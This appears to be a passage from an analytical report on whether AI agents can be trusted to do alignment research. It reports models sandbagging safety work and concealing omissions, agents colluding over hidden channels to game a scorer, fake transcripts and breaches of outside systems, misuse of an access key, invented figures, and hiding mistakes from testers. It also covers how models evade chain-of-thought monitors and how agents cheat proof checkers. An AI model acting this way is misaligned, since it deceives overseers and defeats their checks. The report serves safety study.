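Astra rarely wrote down a decision to do less, but it did less mainly where it had expressed some ethical doubt. Much safety research involves attacking models or training them to misbehave, so Astra may have treated it as slightly suspect. The gap grew by half when OpenAI told Astra to be careful, which also fits this explanation. During reinforcement learning, the gap had grown from almost nothing to 6 points, and OpenAI found that one grader used in that training sometimes scored quiet underperformance higher than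 either a refusal or a finished task. OpenAI has not established that this grader caused the gap.

OpenAI found no sign in Astra's reasoning of a strategy to hold back safety research, and thinks the most likely explanation is excessive caution. The alignment researcher Neel Nanda objected that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. He is right that caution doesn't excuse the concealment. In one case, researchers asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning, and Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention it.

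The effect matters for bootstrapping even if the motive was harmless. About five-eighths as much got done when work was labelled as safety research as when the same work was labelled as capabilities research. A gap like that would put safety research further behind capabilities research, which it already has trouble keeping up with. In everyday use by OpenAI's staff, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. The real rate could be much higher, because most of the underperformance in the experiment came with no such statement.

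Encouragingly, OpenAI confirmed the problem by comparing average performance over many tasks, which Treutlein and colleagues had said auditors would need to do to catch subtle sabotage. The comparison works less well against a model that spoils only a few crucial tasks.

### What developers conclude about their own models

In June, Anthropic (2026) called the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "very low". Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties compared with Fable 5. But in its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

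The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains the argument behind the August estimate. Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could lead to catastrophe. In two of them, the model undermines safety research, either by working below full effort across many tasks or by sabotaging chosen ones. Others include planting flaws in code or training data that would help future misaligned models.

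The most important claim in the argument is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight. Much of the rest depends on it, because Anthropic treats the fact that it hasn't seen severe hidden misalignment as evidence that there is none. Let c be the probability that such misalignment would have left signs that Anthropic noticed. If a sound model never shows such signs, the absence of signs has this likelihood ratio in favour of the model being sound:

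likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (1 − c)

If c is 0.9, the ratio is 10 and a clean record is strong evidence, but if c is 0.2, the ratio is only 1.25. Anthropic acknowledges that sandbagging is hard to detect, so c should be lower for sandbagging than for an attempt to escape. After the attack on Hugging Face described below, Anthropic also became less confident that severe misalignment arises only if somebody trains a model to have it.

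METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and how dangerous they are, has checked some of this reasoning. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" risk deserves more weight than the earlier reassurances, since Anthropic had strong commercial reasons not to make it. Even so, thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the report moderately reassuring, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all.

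### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, is a problem for all of these tests. It is why a pass was such weak evidence in the earlier example of a sabotage test. The size of the effect depends heavily on how often a schemer recognises tests.

Suppose a loyal model passes 99% of sabotage tests, while a schemer always behaves well when it recognises a test and sabotages half the time when it doesn't. If the schemer recognises 20% of tests, it passes 60% of them overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). A pass is then 1.65 times as likely from a loyal model as from a schemer, which raises confidence in the model's loyalty from 50% to 62%. If the schemer recognises 90% of tests, it passes 95% overall, and a pass raises confidence only from 50% to 51%.

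In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, worked with OpenAI to train models not to take covert actions, which OpenAI defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. On 26 evaluations, the training cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run, so better results on such tests could come partly from models getting better at recognising them.

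Models' awareness that they are being tested is now a problem for most serious tests of this kind. UK AISI found that all four Claude models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked to. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 significantly more often than earlier models mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI saw more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, its November model, than in GPT-6 Astra. The two developers measure different things, so their results can't be compared directly, but both found an increase.

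Measuring a model's awareness of being tested doesn't show whether it is pretending. A loyal model can recognise a test too, and a model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise think about it. Developers also mostly count the recognition that a model writes down, so they miss any that it doesn't. The forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises Anthropic's figures for this, and adds that most of the evaluators came from the same model family as the model they were judging.

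GPT-6 Astra's best-known alignment result is hard to interpret. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took hard problems from the same cybersecurity benchmark and placed an extra answer outside the task's permitted scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went out of scope 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This may be a large improvement, but the forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra may instead have recognised the trap. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so the result is weaker evidence than the fall from 48% to zero suggests.

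Making tests more realistic has limits. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), models could hardly tell the software environment of UK AISI's tests from real coding sessions. Models can probably still recognize the tests from the tasks themselves. It may be impossible to offer a model a tempting chance to sabotage its successor without making the situation look like a test.

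Failures are more informative than passes, but they are also hard to interpret. In July, researchers publishing with Anthropic described frontier models covertly changing code, assisting fraud and mislabelling transcripts in simulations. The researchers had designed the simulations to bring out bad behaviour, and a model that treats a simulation as fiction may do things it wouldn't do for real. The cases show that models will sometimes act this way, but they are weak evidence of how often to expect it.

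### Incidents outside the intended test

Real incidents avoid some of these problems because nobody designed them to find out how the model would behave. Several incidents in 2026 started during tests of something else, usually hacking skill.

The most serious incident was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

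OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages on a shared board. About 700 took part in the attack. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole benchmark within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats.

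METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They also deceived people. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake. An excerpt in the forum discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* shows that at least one agent declined to join in and described the activity as malicious. One participant in that discussion criticised OpenAI for restrictive terms of access and wanted investigators to be as independent as those who examine transport accidents.

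The attack lowers confidence in any plan that relies on many copies of a model to supervise one another. Bowkis and colleagues expected copies to share blind spots, but here hundreds of them also shared a plan, and the refusals were too few to stop it.

Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models reached the live systems of real organisations, or about one in 47,000 runs (The Next Web, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*). *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured evaluations, so the models may not have known where the test ended.

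In July, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, all of them in 10 runs (about 8%). This is much higher than Anthropic's rate, but the two aren't directly comparable because Anthropic's covers only breaches of real organisations. Still, UK AISI's figures suggest that smaller violations are far more common than the ones that make the news.

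Some incidents come from ordinary work. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* lists several that OpenAI disclosed in September. One agent used an access key without permission while looking for a county's earnings figures, then made up figures when it couldn't find them. Another knew the right answer to a question about lakes but couldn't provide the web citation it needed, so it published the answer online and cited itself. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly left instructions for later versions of itself on hiding mistakes from testers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that tests before deployment had missed.

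Companies decide which incidents to put on a list like this, and the list doesn't give the total number of cases they were drawn from. It is good evidence that certain behaviours occur, but not of how often they occur.

Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Only weeks before, the original GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score of zero on OpenAI's test for this. Either the good behaviour did not carry over to the next version, or the later tests were better at finding bad behaviour. Both explanations make the earlier score less reassuring. OpenAI's willingness to shelve a finished product is a better sign, because bootstrapping alignment across AI generations is much safer if developers stop when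 one generation fails.

OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. In the system card, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. An agent that does this is a poor research assistant, particularly when its findings are used in an overall safety assessment.

### Reward hacking, disregard of scope or scheming

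Reward hacking, scheming and disregard of scope could together explain most of this behaviour. A model that disregards scope is trying to finish the task it was given, and crosses any boundary in the way. The explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions and have different consequences for AI research.

| Explanation | Where bad behaviour should appear | What should reduce it | Consequence for AI research |
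|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Where an agent can exploit a score or a grader | Scores that are harder to exploit; training that stops rewarding cheats | People must check good scores and claims of success independently |
| Disregard of scope | Where a rule or barrier blocks the task, even if nobody keeps score | Training that rewards staying within limits; narrower access | The results may be sound, but the agents are dangerous to run with broad access |
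| Scheming | Where it serves the hidden objective, especially in safety research and oversight | Nothing that developers could confirm from good behaviour alone | People can't rely on any result that the agent could have influenced |

The Hugging Face attack fits reward hacking best, since the agents put so much work into the scorer. Suppose a reader initially gives reward hacking a 50% chance of being the main cause, disregard of scope 40% and scheming 10%. The reader then learns that the agents concentrated on the scorer, and judges that this had a probability of 0.7 under reward hacking, 0.2 under disregard of scope and 0.1 under scheming. Multiplying each initial probability by the corresponding figure gives 0.35, 0.08 and 0.01. Dividing these by their total, 0.44, gives new probabilities of about 80%, 18% and 2%. The 2% applies only to scheming as the main cause of this attack. The model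 could still scheme in other situations, since a model with a hidden objective can also cheat on a benchmark.

Investigator Ajeya Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one. A commenter on her essay about it pointed out that a system trying very hard to complete a task may find it useful to communicate secretly, hide information or influence its evaluator. Reward hacking can therefore look a lot like scheming from outside, which makes deception weaker evidence of scheming than it first appears. Deception that continued after it had stopped helping with the task would be much stronger evidence.

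Disregard of scope explains the borrowed access key better, because the agent was answering a routine question. It also fits Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Anthropic examined the model's internal representations and concluded that it was aware at the time that it was crossing a line. If so, explaining the rules more clearly won't be enough to prevent such actions.

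Astra's poor work on safety research doesn't fit any of the three neatly. Scheming predicts that a model would do worse work on safety than on capabilities and hide its reasons. But it doesn't obviously predict that excluding the runs that show ethical doubt would nearly close the gap, or that asking Astra to be careful would widen it. Excessive caution predicts both. Training that happened to favour underperforming without saying so could explain the concealment, which would make this partly a case of reward hacking too.

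Reward hacking is the least bad of the three for bootstrapping, because developers can look for it wherever there is a score, as they did with the agents that cheated in Anthropic's alignment experiments. It is still a serious problem for research without a score, where the nearest thing to a reward is a reviewer's approval. Researchers have also found that a model that learns to reward hack during training can go on to attempt sabotage and reason about malicious goals, though nobody trained it to do either.

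Investigators need more than the transcripts to trace a real incident to its cause. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR wants them to establish whether agents took active steps to deceive people, whether copies colluded, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They should also find out whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix addresses that. A full investigation could take months.

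### How far confidence should move

The evidence so far is mixed. Models haven't sabotaged safety research unprompted in UK AISI's tests, but they could tell that they were being tested. One leading model has done worse on safety research in real use, and many agents have joined in a serious attack. Suppose the chance of seeing a record like this were 50% if bootstrapping would work and 70% if it wouldn't. The reader who was 41% confident in bootstrapping after the failed research projects should then be about 33% confident.

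The table gives some results that would move that reader further. The percentages again depend on invented likelihood ratios.

| Test | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of safety research tasks that models can't tell from ordinary work | No sabotage: rise to 50% | Several confirmed cases: fall to 13% |
| Outsiders repeat OpenAI's matched tasks on new models from several developers | Gaps under 1 point: rise to 41% | Gaps of 5 points or more, with no explanation in the models' reasoning: fall to 20% |
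| Independent investigators trace an incident to particular training rewards, and the developer removes them | The behaviour disappears in later models, including on tests the developer hasn't seen: rise to 42% | It returns in a different form: fall to 26% |

The matched tasks require the fewest resources of these tests, and developers could start running them on every new model now. They should keep the task pairs secret, because a model trained on them could learn to close the gap only on those pairs.

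If investigators confirmed that a model in ordinary use had tried, unprompted, to influence the training or testing of its successor for a purpose of its own, confidence in bootstrapping should fall from 33% to about 5%. This assumes such an attempt is ten times as likely if bootstrapping would fail as if it would work. Another year without a confirmed case should raise confidence only a little, because developers might well miss an attempt.

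## Whether models' written reasoning stays readable

OpenAI could link Astra's poor work on safety research to its ethical doubts only because Astra had written those doubts down. Much of the other evidence so far also comes from reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers or acts. Anthropic's monitor read it to find research agents that cheated, and investigators of the Hugging Face attack read it to work out the agents' goals. If this text stops being informative, people will lose the easiest way to see what automated researchers are trying to do.

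### Why the text can reveal intentions

An ordinary language model makes one pass through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes, which limits how much it can work out before it has to write something. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them as working memory. A model that needed a long plan to spoil an experiment unnoticed would have to do some of the planning in text, where a monitor (usually another AI model) could read it.

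Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) made this case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and other organisations. They separated a model's need to reason in text from its tendency to do so. A model may write down easy thoughts out of habit, but a scheming model would find it hard to stop only if it needed the text to reason. They called the opportunity to monitor this reasoning "fragile" because changes in training or design could remove either the need or the tendency.

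OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives another reason to expect honest text. If training rewards only the final answer, a model gains nothing by making its reasoning look good, and training favours whatever reasoning helps it reach the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks its monitor would probably have caught the Hugging Face attack if it had been running.

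### Faithful, legible and monitorable text

A chain of thought is faithful if it states the real causes of what the model does, and legible if people can understand it. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict or detect what the model does by reading the chain of thought. It depends on the monitor as well as the model, since a better monitor can infer more from the same text.

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why OpenAI measures monitorability rather than faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication may skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Its text then isn't completely faithful, but any reader who knows this fact can still follow it. A monitor doesn't need complete faithfulness, which may also be impossible to measure.

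Partial tests of faithfulness are still useful for finding out why monitoring fails. Davies and Bearman list three kinds of unfaithful text, each with its own test:

- The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification. Researchers can plant something that changes the answer and check whether the text mentions it.
- The model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words don't describe that computation. Researchers can alter the text and see whether the answer gets worse as it should.
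- The model encodes its real reasoning in the choice of words. Researchers can paraphrase the text and see whether performance drops, which would suggest that the exact wording mattered.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's December 2025 work introduced 13 tests across 24 task environments. In each test, a model does a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what the model did. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and final answer, or everything. The researchers compare the monitor's answer with one they established separately.

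The tests come in three kinds. In an intervention test, researchers change something, such as by adding a hint to the prompt, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer. In a process test, the model works on a problem with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of a few theorems, and the monitor identifies which solution the model used. In an outcome-property test, the monitor judges something about the result that researchers can check, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

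The score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that flags every run scores 0, because it clears none of the innocent cases, and one that flags half the runs at random scores about 0.25.

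Intervention tests need a correction because a model might have given the same answer without the hint. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer in 20% of runs without a hint and in 80% of runs with a hint pointing to it. The hint's total effect is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so at least 0.60 ÷ 0.80, or 75%, of the wrong answers given with the hint are due to it. If the monitor finds the hint's influence in 60% of all these wrong answers, its corrected true positive rate is 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80. If it also correctly finds no influence in 90% of the runs that the hint did not influence, the score is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

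These scores can fall for reasons unrelated to hidden reasoning. During one large training run, OpenAI's score for detecting sandbagging seemed to drop. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the monitor was trying to explain random mistakes. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether an intervention has a real effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. They report no score if too few problems show an effect.

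The December results were mostly good. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions in almost every setting, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. More reinforcement learning did little to reduce monitorability in the two large runs OpenAI examined, and monitorability even rose early in training. But one test of whether models were telling users what they wanted to hear gave very low scores.

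A small model that reasons at length can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, though it costs more to run. OpenAI calls this extra expense a "monitorability tax". Developers who want safe research agents could choose to pay it, but they would be competing with companies that don't.

### Why developers try not to train on the reasoning

In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that penalising a model for writing "let's cheat" in its reasoning can backfire. Davies and Bearman explain that penalising particular content encourages a model to hide its bad intentions instead of changing its behaviour. A developer who did this would see cleaner transcripts and might wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

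OpenAI therefore tries to keep the graders used in reinforcement learning from seeing the chain of thought. Its chief scientist writes in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the same concern was the main reason the company hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users. Once customers can read the text, a company will want to make it presentable.

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken this rule by letting graders see the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra worry the reviewer would otherwise have had. That is reassuring about these models, but it also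 shows that a developer can break such a rule unintentionally, and outsiders would not have known if OpenAI hadn't disclosed it.

Reasoning can also be unfaithful without any such mistake. In 2025, Anthropic gave models hints and found that they often used a hint without mentioning it. METR replied that many of these hints were too simple to require written reasoning. When METR used hints that models had to work through to exploit, the written reasoning nearly always showed that work. Together, the two results suggest that a monitor should catch complicated plans more reliably than simple biases.

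That conclusion may be too optimistic. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which a model needed its written reasoning to reach an answer, but that reasoning omitted an important influence on the answer. A model can need to write out one part of a task and leave out another part that affected the result.

### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. A monitor that saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. A monitor that saw everything also generally did worse, although Astra's actions alone were somewhat easier to interpret.

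Most of the decline came from Astra writing less, sometimes nothing at all. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap mostly disappeared. It remained in two tests, one about destructive actions and one about whether a patient's opinion had swayed the model's answer to a health question. In those tests, Astra often gave a plausible independent reason for its actions. On impossible coding tasks, it tended to describe a cheat as an ordinary way of organising code, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more open about getting around a rule. OpenAI doesn't think this wording is necessarily deliberate concealment.

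Two other measurements changed more sharply. The first is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning text, such as avoiding certain words. High controllability is bad for monitoring because a scheming model could use the same ability to write misleading text. In March, this had seemed a minor problem. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that in a study of more than 13 models, most succeeded less than 10% of the time, and that reinforcement learning made them worse. In one example, GPT-5.2 noted that it had used a forbidden word, then used it four more times.

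The second is how much a model can do with no written reasoning. UK AISI measured this on competition maths problems by how long a person takes to solve the ones that the model solves half the time.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls its reasoning, OpenAI's test (750–1,250 tokens of reasoning) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controls its reasoning, UK AISI's test | – | 48% | 93% |
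| Maths without written reasoning, in human time | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

UK AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems in training, which would inflate the last figure. But OpenAI found that Astra could do many more tasks without reasoning in text. This weakens the main argument for monitoring, because a scheming model only has to write down the plans it can't make silently.

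Controllability is less direct evidence, because a model that can control its reasoning text may never use this ability to hide anything. Even Astra's control gets much worse over long stretches of reasoning. Across 12 models, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that the relationship between controllability and monitorability depended on the instruction and the test. But *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that more controllable text can be less revealing even if nobody has trained the model to evade monitors.

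OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade monitoring in tests, and Astra did so much more successfully than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning was enough to make the monitor catch less. Monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions still caught nearly all overt sabotage in OpenAI's specialised tests. They were much worse at detecting sandbagging, which is the more likely form of sabotage in research and may involve no suspicious action.

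OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve hard maths problems while doing a programming task, a monitor that saw everything always noticed. So some of the original protection remains for tasks that need long reasoning, but it covers fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning.

The decline extends beyond one company. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible and, at equal length, no more controllable than before. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its strongest models, and found Claude Mythos 5.1 slightly better than Mythos Preview at controlling its reasoning. But Anthropic's audits find less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models. In some tests,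 GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does, according to the system card that thezvi quotes.

### Why it is happening

Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can no longer rely as much on reading models' reasoning. Models have become smarter at working without text, and they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. They also now mix reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning. This last problem should be especially bad in bootstrapping, where many agents would share findings and write reports that graders have to judge.

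In September, OpenAI said it was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct training pressure on Astra's reasoning. But it found that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. So the December finding that reinforcement learning did little harm may not hold for new models, as OpenAI warned at the time.

OpenAI published a longer study in November, covering its models from GPT-5 to Astra. According to the Russian business site Инк, the study linked the decline to design decisions, training methods and efforts to save computing power, as well as to the models' greater ability. If so, developers could reverse part of the decline, though with some trade-offs. The study also found that models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors.

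A change in model design could make the problem much worse. Researchers have built models that do some or all of their reasoning in activations, without putting it into words. A looped model, for example, sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so it can work through more steps without writing them down. Such designs could make models faster and more capable, which gives companies a commercial reason to adopt them.

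The press has reported that Astra uses a looped design, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. OpenAI says it is quite confident that design changes don't explain the rise in controllability, but they may still explain Astra's greater ability without written reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) applies an intervention test, with the same kind of correction, to looped models. Tests like this on research models could give some warning before a company relies on a looped design for its main product.

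### Trend lines and thresholds

Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish five indicators. The first is access for outsiders to the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design. The other four are how legible the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour goes undetected by monitors, and how much access to the reasoning improves the monitors' performance. An audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found that none of them provides all five, but at least one of the companies has provided each indicator.

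The table combines some of these indicators with the measurements above. The warning levels are suggestions.

| Trend line | Where it stands | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's score with reasoning and actions, minus its score with actions alone | Positive, but Astra's reasoning adds less than GPT-5.6 Sol's | Close to zero on tests of subtle sabotage |
| Maths a model can do without text, in human time | 30.9 minutes for Astra | Several hours, or long enough to plan sabotage of a research task |
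| Control of reasoning text at a fixed length | 60.9% for Astra at about 1,000 tokens | Above 50% at the lengths models need for hard research |
| Legibility, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) | Astra's text is mostly understandable but compressed | An average below 3, or a steady fall during long tasks |
| Share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses | Low for overt sabotage, high for deliberate underperformance | Above 10% for any type that could spoil a safety assessment |

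The second row may be the most important, because it tracks how much a model can plan without writing out its reasoning. Astra's figure is 8.6 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and another 8.6-fold increase would take it to nearly four and a half hours. Two models are too few to establish a trend. The test also uses competition maths, which is not the same as planning sabotage, so researchers should run it on planning tasks too.

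Legibility needs its own measurement because a strong monitor could still understand text that people can't. In a report on misbehaviour, OpenAI has already published plain-language translations alongside some agents' reasoning. People who have to rely on an AI translator also have to trust its translations. UK AISI has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning gets harder to read later in a task, so tests that stop after one answer may miss some of the decline.

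All these figures depend on the model, the monitor and the length of reasoning, so a comparison is fair only if at least two of these stay fixed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that other developers can use OpenAI's published tests. It compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, whose full reasoning is public. Outsiders can't repeat such tests on most leading models because companies keep the raw reasoning private. One good reason for doing so is that competitors could use the reasoning to train their own models.

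OpenAI has promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was worse in some tests. The Astra system card doesn't give a figure for the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to it. A published limit would be much better evidence of restraint, particularly if somebody outside the company measured models against it.

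### Why bootstrapping loses more than its rivals

In bootstrapping, agents would produce far more research than people can check, but a monitor can read all of their reasoning at little cost. That reasoning may also show why an experiment failed, which the finished paper may leave out.

Less readable reasoning would also weaken several results that supporters of bootstrapping rely on. The low rate of cheating that Anthropic reports for research agents depends partly on what models write. So do its claim that it would have noticed severe hidden misalignment and most measurements of evaluation awareness. Tools that read activations aren't yet reliable enough to replace the text.

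The rival plans depend much less on readable reasoning, because they don't rely on the judgement of AI researchers. If reasoning became unreadable, they would lose some early warnings, since transcripts of AI systems planning misbehaviour can help persuade governments to act. But a company's admission that it can no longer monitor its models may also persuade them. After OpenAI announced Astra, US Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for an assessment of the risks.

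Suppose a decline like this were 50% likely if bootstrapping would work and 65% likely if it wouldn't. A reader who was 33% confident in bootstrapping after the sabotage tests and incidents should then be about 27% confident. The change is modest because longer reasoning restores much of what monitors lost, and monitors that also see actions still catch most overt sabotage. The decline should be nearly as likely whether or not a halt would work, so it should hardly change confidence in a halt.

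Confidence in bootstrapping should fall much further if a developer gave safety research to agents that did most of their hard thinking outside text, and no replacement for monitoring had passed independent tests. If this were 0.3 times as likely in worlds where bootstrapping works as in worlds where it doesn't, the reader's confidence should drop from 27% to 10%. If secret tests run by outsiders instead showed that two new generations of leading models were easier to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the reader's confidence from 27% to about 43%.

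Developers could act before those generations arrive by reserving safety research for the models that are easiest to monitor, even if those models are slower and cost more to run. That would be a sign that a company will give up some speed for safety, though the practice becomes harder to sustain as newer models get better at research.

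## Formal proof and verification tools

If people can no longer read a model's reasoning, they may still be able to use some of its work if it comes with a machine-checkable proof. The plan to run powerful AI only with a proof of its safety depends entirely on such proofs. Bootstrapping could use them too, so progress in proof tools is harder to interpret than it first seems.

### How a proof assistant works

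A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs as code. Most of the results below use Lean, in which a small core program, the kernel, checks every step against fixed rules of logic, no matter who wrote the proof. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing such proofs one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

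An untrusted AI can still try to get around the proof checker. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can weaken the theorem, leave a step unfinished behind Lean's placeholder "sorry", or add an axiom that assumes what it should prove. The paper's system, EasyProver, built mainly at Amazon Web Services, freezes the theorem statement before the agent starts and separately checks the finished file for unfinished steps and unapproved axioms. People then have to trust only the statement, the permitted axioms and the kernel.

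The statement is usually the hardest of these to get right. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, use the example of finding the largest number in a non-empty list of integers. The specification has two requirements:

1. result ∈ list
2. z ≤ result, for every z in the list

This program meets them. If the list has one number, the program returns it. Otherwise, it uses the same method to find m, the largest of the numbers after the first, and returns the larger of m and the first number.

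The proof works by induction on the length of the list. For a single number, both requirements hold. For a longer list, the proof assumes the program works on everything after the first number, so m is one of those numbers and none of them is larger. The program returns the larger of m and the first number, so its result is in the list and no number in the list is larger. The program is therefore correct for every possible list, whereas tests could cover only some of them.

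Now suppose whoever writes the specification forgets the first requirement. A program that adds up the absolute values of the numbers meets the remaining one. Given 3, 8 and 5, it returns 16, which is at least as large as each of them. Lean would accept a proof that the program meets this requirement for every list, but the program doesn't find the largest number.

Such mistakes happen in practice. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) found that a handful of the specifications they inspected had trivial solutions, in some cases because the people who wrote them had left something out. Li and colleagues look for weak specifications by deliberately breaking the original program and checking that the specification rejects the broken versions. That is a good test for ordinary software, where a working program already exists, but nobody has a working safe superintelligence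 to use as the original.

### How fast the tools are improving

AI systems have become much better at writing formal proofs, especially in mathematics.

| Test | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench: university competition problems, in Lean | Over 50% (August 2025) | 99.6%, or 669 of 672 (October 2026) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad, formal versions | 5 of 6 problems (2025) | 6 of 6 (2026) |
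| DafnyBench: filling in missing proof hints in a program | 68% (2024) | 89% for the best single model (2025) |
| Writing a program and its proof from a specification | – | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean (September 2025) |
| AEGIS: proving statements about translated Rust programs | – | 52.7% within 30 minutes each (October 2026) |

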